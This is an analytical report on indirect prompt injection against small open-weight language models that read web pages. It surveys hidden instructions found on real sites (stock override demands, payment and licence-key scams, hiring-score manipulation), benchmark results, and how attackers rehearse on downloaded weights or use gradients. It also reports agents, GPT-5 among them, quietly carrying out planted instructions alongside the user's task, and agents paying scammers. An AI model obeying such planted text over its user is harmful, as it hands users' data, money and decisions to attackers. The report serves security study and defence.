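# Small open-weight language models reading untrusted web content: the security risk and the proposed guardrails

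## What happens when a local language model reads a public web page

Small open-weight language models are text-generating programs that anyone can download and run on their own computer. People use them to summarise web pages, search the web and extract facts from large collections of pages, often to avoid paying a provider for every request or giving it their private data. But anyone who can write on a web page can put instructions there, and the model may follow those instead of the user's. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

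The argument that small open-weight models should not read the open web at all depends on separate claims about web pages, small models and what changes when people run a model themselves. These claims are easier to judge once it is clear what the software does with a page.

### Parameters, weights and tokens

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed when people use the model afterward. Developers give the number of parameters in billions, so "8B" means 8 billion parameters. In this report, a small model is one with up to about that many.

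A model is open-weight if its developer has published the trained parameters for download, even if the training data and training code stay secret. Self-hosting means running such a model on one's own hardware instead of calling a provider's service, and it now takes little effort. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the download page of one open-weight model, lists a single command that fetches the weights and starts a local server with a web interface. Small models don't need special machines. A model with 4 billion parameters, compressed to about four bits each, fits in roughly 5 GB of memory.

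Five families of small models appear often in the research. The current generation of Google's Gemma, Gemma 4, came out in April 2026, and Google DeepMind lists five sizes: E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B and 31B. *Gemma 4* (Willison, 2026) explains that the "E" stands for "effective", because the two smallest models also store extra lookup tables that aren't counted in the label. Google built those two for phones and browsers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 goes down to 0.8B and includes a 9B model, just above the cutoff for small models. Mistral offers Ministral 3 at 3B and 8B, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, from early 2025, has 3.8B. Meta's small Llama models are older: Llama 3.1 8B and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 all date from 2024. Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, but at 30B it is not a small model. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes it as intended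 for local uses that include document analysis and personal assistants.

Before any of these models processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once, including its own answer. Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, lists a context window of 128K tokens, about the length of a novel, for the smallest models and up to 256K for the larger ones.

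### One page, from fetch to answer

Suppose someone with a 4B model on a laptop wants a summary of a web page that reviews a hotel. An ordinary program fetches the page from the server, and the model itself never connects to the internet. The server sends back headers, which are technical notes that a browser never displays, and a body, usually in HTML, the markup language of the web.

The program then passes the page to the model. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes four forms the page can take: plain text with the markup stripped, HTML with its tags, comments and scripts, the raw server response including the headers, or a structured snapshot of the page as opened in a browser. Local users have a practical reason to prefer plain text because it is short. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages, 20.3% of the runs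 on HTML and 25.8% of those on raw responses ended in errors because the input overflowed some models' context windows. With plain text, the figure was 0.7%.

However, stripping the HTML also removes the styling that shows which text was hidden. If the page's author wrote a sentence in white letters on a white background, it can't be distinguished from visible text in the plain-text version.

Next, the program puts everything into the chat template, a fixed format that uses reserved vocabulary entries, called control tokens, to mark where each turn of the conversation begins and ends. The developer's standing instructions go into a system turn, and the user's request goes into a user turn. The simplest programs also put the page text in the user turn, right after the request, while other programs put it in a separate turn for tool results. A final marker opens the model's turn.

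By now there is only one row of numbers. Write *s* for the tokens of the system text, *u* for those of the user's request and *d* for those of the page. The model produces each token of its answer *y* from the probability

p(yₜ | s, u, d, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which depends on everything to the right of the bar at once. No term in it records who wrote what. The template marks the edges of turns, and a model can learn to give turns different weight, but the border between *u* and *d* inside a single turn is at best a line break or a phrase like "here is the page". Training has also taught the model that imperative sentences are usually requests for it to carry out. An imperative sentence in *d* has the same shape as one in *u*. And there is a lot more of *d*: if the request takes 20 tokens and the page 3,000, the page's author has supplied over 99% of what the two of them contribute.

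The model then generates its answer token by token, and the program shows it to the user. In an agent, the program also searches the answer for tool calls, such as a request to open a file or send a message, and carries them out.

### Indirect prompt injection, jailbreaking and data poisoning

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Besides web pages, Google (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invites as places where such instructions can be planted. According to *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), the attack may not need any direct input from the user, since some assistants process incoming data unprompted.

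In an indirect injection the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, trying to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. People often confuse the two. An injection may also ask for something ordinary, like recommending a shop or forwarding an email, so a model that reliably refuses harmful requests could still comply. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses the term "jailbreak methods" for the wording tricks inside planted instructions, such as fake authority or text split into harmless-looking fragments. These tricks help an injection get past a model's safeguards, but the user is still the victim.

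Data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection. The attacker tampers with training data, which changes the model's parameters and harms every user of the model until someone retrains it. An injection leaves the parameters unchanged, and its effect ends when the text leaves the context window. Some programs save page text in a searchable collection and later feed passages from it to the model, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, warns of "RAG poisoning", in which malicious page text gets into such a collection. This is an intermediate case, because the parameters are still unchanged but the planted instruction may take effect weeks after the program fetched the page.

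### Three deployments

How much harm a planted instruction can do depends on what the surrounding software does with the model's output. Three set-ups cover most of the possibilities.

The *summariser* hands one page to the model and shows the answer to a person. It has no tools and no private data in its context, so an attacker can change only the words of the answer. The model might leave the complaints out of a hotel review, describe a fake login page as the official one, or refuse to summarise at all. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report by Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, rates an AI that can only summarise as low-risk. That seems right compared with the alternatives, but people ask for summaries of pages they don't intend to read, so a doctored summary is hard to notice. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*,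 by Gibney, also of Forcepoint, demonstrates such an attack in the laboratory on an unguarded email summariser, using an instruction hidden with common HTML tricks.

The *assistant* also reads pages, but its model's output can trigger actions such as searching the user's mail, opening files and sending messages. A planted instruction could make it find a confidential message and forward it to a stranger, or delete a folder. If it can also make payments, an attacker can try to steal money directly. An attacker who knows the user's email address can also send the instruction by email, without waiting for the assistant to visit a web page.

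The *batch pipeline* works through thousands of pages without anyone watching, has the model extract a record from each (a name, a price, a rating) and writes the records to a database. An attacker who controls a page can put a false price on it without injecting any instructions. A planted instruction can also break the format of the record or provoke endless output that uses up computing time. When the program puts several pages into one context, an instruction on one page can alter the records of the others. Khodayari and colleagues found a real example aimed at hiring software, which called for top marks for one candidate and a five-point deduction for all the rest. If the pipeline makes decisions, the attacker may want to influence one. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, although the team knows of no confirmed case in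 which such an attack worked on a deployed system.

Small probabilities also matter more in a pipeline because it processes so many pages. If a share *q* of pages carries a planted instruction and the model follows a share *p* of those, a run over *N* pages produces about *N × q × p* corrupted records. Someone who summarises ten pages a day can ignore a value of *p* that would be a nuisance in a run over ten million pages.

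### What researchers have found on public pages

The best available estimate of *q* comes from Khodayari and colleagues. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. That half contained 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. They added targeted searches in Censys and Shodan, two services that index machines connected to the internet. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches. The others were mostly false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Only 12,075 of the confirmed instances come from the 1.2 billion URLs, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. The rest come from the targeted searches and can't be used to estimate how common the practice is.

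That is about eight pages in a million. Since the models in the study obeyed only a single-digit percentage of the instructions, a pipeline that read a million random pages might well finish without one corrupted record. These traps are therefore rarer than commonly believed, at least in the kind of text this search could find. Khodayari and colleagues say their figure is a lower bound, because the search missed unusual wording, most languages other than English, text inside images, pages behind a login, and sites that show AI agents a different version. Real users also don't pick pages at random. The rates were lowest among the 10,000 most popular domains and higher in some sectors, notably job listings, shopping and web hosting.

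The instances are also repetitive. They reduce to 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of all instances. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, is a demand that the model ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Another appears on 1,463 pages across only two hosts. Nearly all the instances (99%) are outright attempts to replace the model's task. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by purpose, as shown below. An instance can have several purposes, so the counts add up to more than the total of 15,387.

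| Purpose | Instances | Hosts | What the author is after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Junk output, mostly random or endless text; in 157 cases database or system commands |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | No training on, or reuse of, personal or copyrighted material |
| AI bot identification | 3,096 | 245 | A telltale phrase or action that exposes an automated reader |
| Unclear override | 2,632 | 121 | A new task with no evident purpose |
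| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise, citations, links or a better ranking |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | The system prompt, passwords or keys |

Much of this is defence or spite, and some of it is plainly a joke, such as a request for the word "cabbage" five million times. In the Common Crawl part, 80.6% of the instances are in content that the site's own operator published, and the main targets are bulk text scrapers. Khodayari and colleagues count disruption as offensive, but much of it looks like website owners retaliating against AI companies. The motive makes little difference to someone running a model on a laptop, because junk text meant for a scraper also spoils a private summary.

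About 87% of the instances were invisible to human readers, with 70% in places that browsers never display, such as headers, comments and metadata, and most of the remainder hidden by styling tricks like matching text and background colours. The team could confirm only 236 instances that were visible on the page. Slightly more than half of all instances, 7,887, were in the headers, and a program that passes on only extracted text drops those before the text reaches the model. The instructions also often persist. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained one.

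Malicious cases seem to be growing from a low base. In April 2026 Google published its own search of several editions of Common Crawl. It used pattern matching to find candidates and its Gemini model to classify them, and people then checked the results. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the post gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could mean a handful of extra pages or thousands. Google found that most of the attempts were crude. Few were attempts at data theft, and the example it showed was a website author's experiment.

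Sewani's report for Forcepoint appeared in the same week and describes ten live pages. One has full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal transfer in an HTML comment, including which buttons to press. Another uses the page's metadata to steer agents to a donation link on Stripe, a payment service. Sewani treats all ten as attacks, but some probably weren't serious. One author asks for a poem about corn as a fallback, and another, who demands an API key, also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise. The report documents the pages' contents but offers no evidence that any agent paid.

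The campaigns that Zscaler described in mid-2026 look more like organised crime. In one, the attackers built fake documentation for a Python library and manipulated search results so that coding agents looking for help would find it. Hidden text and structured metadata presented a $3 licence key, payable by card or in cryptocurrency, as the fix for an error. Zscaler linked ten code repositories to the same operator. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and contained hidden instructions to rank the fake site first. Zscaler tested 26 models on the fake documentation, using an agent with a sandboxed payment tool and no spending limit. The agent paid when running on four of them, none of which was a small open-weight model. The attackers' wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam asked for, possibly from earlier frauds. The search manipulation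 is worrying because it can lead a user's query straight to a malicious page, even if such pages are as rare as eight in a million.

### The argument to be tested

The case against small open-weight models for this kind of work has four premises:

1. Public web pages carry planted instructions.
2. Small models obey such instructions more often than large ones.
3. Published weights help attackers, who can rehearse on their own copy of the model.
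4. Self-hosting removes the protections that a provider builds around its models.

The conclusion is that small open-weight models are poorly suited to reading untrusted pages, but only the second premise concerns size. If that premise were false, the third and fourth would still be reasons against self-hosting a 30B model like Muse Glimmer. If it were the only true premise, a small model behind a provider's service would have the same problem as one on a laptop.

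## Whether smaller models obey planted instructions more often

Common practical advice already assumes that smaller models obey planted instructions more often. The documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their files and messages, warns against running weak model tiers on untrusted content. Tiers range from cheap, fast models to expensive, capable ones. The advice is strictly about capability, but it covers small models because they are usually less capable than large ones.

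### Why size might matter, in either direction

People who give this advice usually argue first that larger models understand text better. A model that understands both a hotel review and the user's request well is more likely to notice that a demand for random numbers doesn't belong in the review. Developers may also put more effort into attacking their best models during training and teaching them to resist, so a small model may have been trained on fewer planted instructions. Small models also tend to lose track of long texts well before they reach the limit of their context window. If the user's request came 10,000 tokens ago and the page's instruction came 50 tokens ago, the model may follow the page's instruction because it is more recent.

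It is equally plausible that larger models obey planted instructions more often, because they are better at following instructions. A model that can find and understand a request buried in a long text will also find and understand one written by an attacker. Many attacks also take several steps, such as finding a file, reading it and sending its contents elsewhere. A weak model may attempt these steps and fail, which counts as resistance in an experiment that measures only completed attacks.

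Small models may also be able to tell a request from quoted material. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same commands in two roles, once as a request to carry out and once as part of a note to summarise. They trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal state just before it answered. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored about 0.92 for both models. It did so even when the team reversed the link between role and quotation marks so that the classifier could not rely on punctuation.

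However, a model can hold this information without using it. In a separate test, Qwen-2.5-7B had to choose between a weather tool and a calculator, and the team altered only the part of its internal state that distinguishes instructions from data. Models process text in successive layers. Altering this part in layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice, while altering it in layers 18 to 22 changed 82% to 98% of the choices. So models of this size can represent the difference, at least in short, tidy prompts, and their failures may come from how they use it later. The largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether larger models use the same information better.

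### What 13 models did with instructions from real pages

Khodayari and colleagues ran the most relevant test for ordinary web reading. They took 100 different planted instructions from those they had found in their search of the web, each with a page on which it appeared, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model read every page in four forms (plain text, HTML, raw response and snapshot), for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers checked by hand whether the model had followed the instruction in each run and whether it had pointed the instruction out. They grouped the models by size, except for two closed models whose size is not public.

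| Class | Models | Runs | Obeyed | Pointed out the instruction | Ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8B) | 3 | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 57 (4.8%) | 195 (16.2%) |
| Medium (8B to 70B) | 5 | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 414 (20.7%) | 284 (14.2%) |
| Large (70B and up) | 3 | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 166 (13.8%) | 144 (12.0%) |
| Closed | 2 | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 201 (25.1%) | 31 (3.9%) |

The small models obeyed seven times as often as the medium ones and more than three times as often as the large ones. Across all 13 models, the rate also varied with how the page was represented, from 3.9% on plain text to 1.1% on HTML and on snapshots and 0.2% on raw responses. On plain text, the small models obeyed 8.0% of the time, while the other classes stayed between 2.4% and 3.4%. This is a problem for people with little memory to spare, because plain text uses the least memory but is also the format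 in which small models obey most often.

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the higher rate on plain text to the missing markup, which would have shown the models that an instruction was hidden. But the small models seem to have made less use of such clues even when the markup was present. They obeyed in 8.0% of the plain-text runs, or about 24 of 300, so about 26 of their 50 cases came from the other three representations, where the medium and closed models hardly ever obeyed.

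A model that runs out of context produces no summary and counts as not having obeyed, which makes HTML and raw responses look safer than they are. These errors don't explain the gap between the classes, though. Among runs that didn't end in an error, the small models obeyed in 5.0%, the large ones in 1.3%, and the medium and closed ones in 0.7% each. The small models had the most errors, so counting those runs as resistance makes them look slightly safer than they are.

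The recognition rates fit the idea that small models are worse at spotting deceit, but they don't measure resistance to it. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction and then followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. In roughly three quarters of their runs, the small models wrote a summary without either obeying the instruction or warning about it.

The bigger problem is that the classes group dissimilar models. The small class consists of LFM-2 2.6B, Qwen3.5 0.8B and Llama 3.1 8B, so its largest member is ten times the size of its smallest. An average of 8% on plain text could mean 8% for each of them, or 24% for one and zero for the other two. The models also differ in age. Llama 3.1 8B and the 70B version in the large class date from 2024, while three of the five medium models belong to the much newer Qwen3.5 family. This age difference may be why the medium class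 did better than the large one, a result that size can't explain.

"Size" is also ambiguous here. Judging by its name, the medium model Qwen3.5 35B-A3B activates only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for any given token, which makes it smaller than Llama 3.1 8B by that measure. Another model, Qwen3.5 9B, is in the medium class by a margin of a billion parameters and still runs on a well-equipped laptop. People who want to run a model at home can therefore choose one outside the class with the worst record.

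How much the gap matters depends on how many planted instructions a model reads. The earlier estimate was about eight affected pages in a million. If a program used a small model to convert a million random pages to plain text, the model would be expected to obey 8 × 0.08 = 0.64 times, compared with 0.19 to 0.27 times for the other classes. The small model would have a 53% chance of finishing the run without obeying any planted instructions. This calculation is rough because the experiment used 100 different instructions, while the web repeats a few templates thousands of times.

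Now suppose that the model reads 50 pages that all carry an instruction, perhaps because an attacker has manipulated the search results for a certain topic. If it obeys each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it obeys at least once is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

Over 50 pages, the chance of at least one corrupted summary is 98% at the small models' rate of 8.0%, and between 70% and 82% at the other classes' rates of 2.4% to 3.4%. On average, a small model would corrupt about four of the 50 summaries, and a larger one between one and two.

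### Stronger attacks and agents with tools

Most of the instructions planted on real pages are crude, and they can affect little when the model is only writing a summary. Larger models have a much less consistent advantage when researchers write stronger attacks and give the models tools.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, each running an agent that worked through a computer's command line in a sealed-off test environment. During 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files and setting up software, the agent came across planted instructions in file contents, configuration files and program output. The 56 attacks tried to make it leak passwords, create administrator accounts or install unverified software, among other things. For the 26,220 undefended runs, another language model read the record of each run and judged whether the planted instruction had influenced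 the agent's actions, and a program looked for concrete traces, such as altered credentials.

The table shows the seven open-weight models, with two from OpenAI for comparison. The last column gives the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, again according to the judging model.

| Model | Judged compromised | Traces of the attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
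| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.7% | 11.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.8% | 9.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4% | 6.9% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.9% | 14.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 18.4% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that model size has no consistent link with robustness. The larger model obeyed planted instructions less often within Llama and Gemma, but more often within Qwen2.5. The small Qwen3 4B had the lowest rate of any open-weight model, although it is a generation newer than the other two Qwen models and the team tested it on fewer than half as many runs.

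GPT-5 is the best example of the opposite hypothesis. According to the run records, it often treated planted instructions as legitimate preparation for the user's task and carried out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the result would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

Competence also matters when comparing GPT-5 with Llama 3.2 3B, because which model is safer may depend on whether one counts attempts or damage. The judging model rated Llama as more vulnerable (29.9% against 26.3%), but GPT-5 was clearly worse when measured by the traces left behind (25.8% against 16.2%). The likely reason is that Llama often started on the attack and then failed to complete it, as it failed at most of its ordinary tasks. I would treat these results with caution, since the two scores don't always flag the same runs, and a comparison with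 human reviewers showed that the judging model tends to miss compromised runs.

The software around the model also made a large difference. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks on the same models inside two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 102 worked again. The rates in the table are therefore specific to one simple agent program, and the models might rank differently in another.

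A second way to get strong attacks is to let people compete. For *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) built a game in which 947 players attacked AI applications and produced 194,331 different attacks. They ran the 210 most effective attacks five times each against 34 models, in ten scenarios with three levels of protection. Each model's score is the average success of these attacks, from 0 to 1. Some scenarios involve planted instructions, while in others the attacker talks to the model directly.

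Bazinska and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions within six groups of models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. When the models answered without reasoning, the larger versions were not significantly more secure and were occasionally less secure. Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, made most models more secure, but it made the smallest versions, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, less secure. Perhaps reasoning is as likely to lead a very small model to follow the attacker's request as to reject it. With reasoning switched on, larger versions did modestly better than smaller ones. None of the open-weight models in this size comparison had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the lack of a size effect among large models may not carry over to models that people run on laptops.

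Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition solely on planted instructions, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. A successful attack usually had to make the agent perform a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final answer. Participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Attackers on the open web rarely know this much, so the success rates are best read as an upper limit for attacks of this kind.

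In the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the cheapest of the three, even though only Haiku had reasoning switched on. This is the clearest support for OpenClaw's advice about tiers, but the effect is small compared with the differences between families. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a top model at the time, succeeded 8.5% of the time, 17 times the rate for Opus. Across all 13 models, attack success correlated only weakly with scores on a difficult science test (−0.31), and the correlation could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues say only that capability might go with robustness within a family, and they think that the family and its training matter more.

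The order of the Claude models also varies between tests. In the tests by Bazinska and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 with reasoning was the most secure of all the models, ahead of Sonnet 4.5. Developers don't publish the sizes of these models, so neither ranking is direct evidence about the effect of parameter count. Every open-weight model in the competition had at least 70 billion parameters.

Agents with tools are very different from a batch pipeline that reads documents and assigns ratings. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer test, in which 13 models reviewed scientific papers containing hidden instructions and scored each paper from 0 to 35. The instructions were in tiny white type at the bottom of the last page, and the conversion software passed them to the models with the rest of the text.

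The effects bore little relation to model size. The most effective attacks raised the scores given by Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 22B by between 12 and 14 points, enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Qwen3 30B, which is about as large, was much less affected, with most of its average changes between −0.8 and +2.3 points. Several very different attacks raised the scores given by Tülu 3, an 8B model, by the same 7.21 points. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that it had stopped evaluating the paper and fallen back on a fixed verdict. If so, the attacks confused the model and it did not really obey them, although the paper still received a higher score.

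In the reviewing tests, GPT-5 was more resistant than GPT-5 Mini. One attack raised the scores GPT-5 Mini gave by 1.84 points and those GPT-5 gave by 0.34. In the command-line tests, however, GPT-5 did much worse than GPT-5 Nano. The two comparisons use different small models, but the contrast suggests that a larger model can be more robust at one task and less robust at another. An instruction to raise the score is suspicious in a review, whereas a software agent constantly reads files that legitimately tell it what to install.

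### The smallest models

These studies provide little evidence about models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, the sizes most people can run without special hardware. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 1B to 7B with 94 hostile prompts each. The prompts succeeded 71.3% of the time against Qwen3 1.7B, 62.8% against Gemma 3 1B, 34.0% against DeepSeek-R1 1.5B and 30.9% against Llama 3.2 1B. None succeeded against the other six models.

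Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that size alone does not explain safety. Their results seem to contradict this, since every model up to 1.7B failed often and no model of 3B or larger failed at all. The test included a smaller and a larger version of four model families, and in each family only the smaller one followed the planted instructions. Taken at face value, this would be the strongest evidence for a size effect in any of these studies.

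But the zeros are doubtful, because Phi-3 and Mistral 7B frequently returned nothing and the scoring treated an empty answer as safe. An empty answer doesn't follow the planted instruction, but it doesn't summarise the page either. A study that measured utility as well as safety would have counted these runs as utility failures.

A second test in the same paper, with 73 longer prompts, gives more reason for doubt. Llama 3.2 3B, which had scored 0% in the first test, produced forbidden material in 36 of the 52 runs it completed. Qwen3 1.7B, the worst model in the first test, did so in only 8 of 55. Qwen3 4B, which had also scored 0%, completed no runs. Because the ranking changed this much between two sets of prompts, it is a poor guide to how the models would behave in other situations.

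Web reading is a third situation, which Jaiswal and colleagues did not test. They typed the prompts directly into the model and counted an attack as successful when the answer contained something the model should have refused to produce. This test is closer to jailbreaking than to indirect injection.

Other evidence about very small models is thin but mostly points in the same direction. Llama 3.2 3B had the highest rate of judged compromise among the open-weight models in the command-line tests. Two of the three small models that summarised real pages had fewer than 3 billion parameters. Reasoning backfired only in the tiniest models that Bazinska and colleagues tested, although their exact sizes are unknown. If size has an effect of its own, it is probably largest in the smallest models, but the Qwen3 4B results make any exact cutoff uncertain.

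### What else changes with size

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, and some of these differences seem to matter more than size. The most obvious is model family. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B have almost the same number of parameters but reacted to hidden text in papers in completely different ways. Families differ in their training, meaning the data, the order of the training stages and the amount of practice with hostile text. Developers can train even small models to resist planted instructions.

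Release date is another factor. Bazinska and colleagues found that newer models were generally more secure than their predecessors. In the competition, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more robust than Nova 1 Premier, even though "Lite" normally marks a cheaper tier than "Premier". Dziemian and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part, by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks. Of these, 16% worked, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model because some of the attacks had been developed against the older one. Still, replacing a small model from 2024 with a small model from 2026 may improve security more than moving to a larger model from 2024.

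A model that understands its task is more likely to notice an instruction that doesn't belong there, but it is also better at carrying out an attack. Noticing the instruction probably matters more in a summary, where obeying takes one line of text, while the ability to complete the attack can matter more in a long task with many commands. This would explain why small models did worst on web pages while GPT-5 did so badly at the command line, although no study has tested the explanation directly.

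To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to test models from one family and release, trained the same way and ranging from about 1B to 70B, on the same pages. The closest comparisons in these studies are two by Nguyen and colleagues. The rate of judged compromise was about five points lower for Gemma 3 27B than for Gemma 3 12B, but about five points higher for Qwen2.5 32B than for Qwen2.5 14B. Neither pair includes a small model. Llama 3.1 8B did better than the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, but the two come from different releases, and that comparison stops at 8B.

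In one experiment on real pages, the small models as a group obeyed planted instructions more often than the larger ones. But there is little support for a general rule that models with fewer parameters obey more often. A person choosing a model would learn more from testing it on the intended task than from its parameter count.

### Whether the rate matters at all

People who argue against local models often cite *The Security Paradox of Local LLMs* (2025), an article by the software company Quesma. Quesma tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as a coding assistant and reported success rates of 95% and 43.5% for two kinds of attack. These rates are far higher than any in the experiments on web pages, but they aren't comparable because the hostile text was part of the user's own request, so the model was obeying its user. Quesma also only spot-checked GPT-5, so there is no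 comparable rate for a larger model. And with 20 billion parameters, gpt-oss-20b is well above the cutoff for small models. The result shows that this model will write dangerous code for a user who asks in the right way, but not how often a small model obeys instructions planted in a web page, or that a large model would obey them less often.

In the Hacker News discussion of the article, Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", raised a more basic objection. He argued that developers have to assume an attacker can inject instructions into any model, so it doesn't matter whether a small one is easier to fool. A system is unsafe if it relies on the model to resist those instructions.

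The competition's results support him where attackers are persistent. Attackers succeeded against all 13 models, and the number of successes against each grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker needs about 140 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success, compared with eight at 8.5%. The lower rate means more effort, but 140 emails cost almost nothing to send. The averages hide some variation between scenarios, since participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 that counted towards the results.

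Attackers can also reuse the same attack on different models. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. An attacker who can fool Opus 4.5 can therefore probably fool the rest with little extra effort.

However, the same experiment also provides the best reply to Willison. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Most instructions on public web pages are crude stock texts, written by people who don't know which model will read them and can't try again with a better version. A more robust model does prevent harm from such mass, untargeted attacks, and halving the obedience rate halves the number of corrupted summaries.

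How much weight each argument should carry depends on the harm a single successful attack could do. If an assistant can send private files to a stranger, even a 0.5% success rate is too high to let it read the open web unguarded, and using a larger model changes little. Some bad records are tolerable in a pipeline that only copies hotel ratings into a database, and there the difference between 8% and 2.4% on affected pages may determine whether the results are usable.

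## What published weights and self-hosting change for attacker and defender

An attacker can practise on a copy of an open-weight model of any size, and may then need only one attempt on the real target. Open-weight models are not always self-hosted. Some companies rent out access to them, and those companies' customers use a published model behind someone else's filters.

| Set-up | Can an attacker get a copy of the model? | Who, besides the user, can filter requests and watch for abuse? | Who decides when the model changes? |
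|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, provider's service | No | The provider | The provider |
| Open-weight model, hosting company | Yes | The hosting company | The hosting company |
| Open-weight model, own machine | Yes | Nobody | The user |

### What an attacker can do with a copy

Without a copy of the model, an attacker who succeeds 0.5% of the time may have to send the victim the 140 or so emails mentioned earlier, any of which could expose the attack. With a copy, the attacker can test emails privately and send only the version that worked. A thousand tests would have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one success and, at ten seconds each, would take less than three hours. No provider sees the failed attempts, so nobody closes the attacker's account or uses them to train a more robust model.

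Rehearsals don't fully reproduce the conditions of a real attack, though. The attacker has the parameters and writes the page text *d*, but has to guess the system text *s* and the user's request *u*. An instruction that works when the user asks for a summary may fail when the user asks what breakfast costs. The attacker also doesn't know whether the user's program will pass on the HTML or only the text.

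Attackers can also practise on a closed model by paying for access to it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public test environment where agents handle simulated email, banking and travel. The model was then among the most resistant to hijacking, CAISI's term for indirect prompt injection against agents. CAISI developed attacks tailored to the model without needing its weights, and these succeeded far more often than the standard attacks. A good part of the attacker's advantage therefore comes from being able to practise at all, and a downloaded copy mainly makes practice cheaper and more private.

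Published weights give an attacker access to gradients, which no ordinary service offers. Suppose the attacker wants the model to give a particular answer *y\**. With the weights, a program can calculate the probability p(y\* | s, u, d) and its gradient, which indicates roughly how a small change at each point in the page text would affect that probability. An automated search can then focus on promising changes. Researchers call this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's behavior and has to find improvements by trial and error.

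It is uncertain how much gradients help attackers with indirect prompt injection in practice. A clean way to measure this would be to attack the same model twice with the same budget, once with gradients and once without. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed doesn't provide this comparison, because its participants worked only from the models' behaviour. It is reasonable to expect a white-box attacker to do better, since that attacker can also use every black-box method, but these tests give no reliable figure for the difference.

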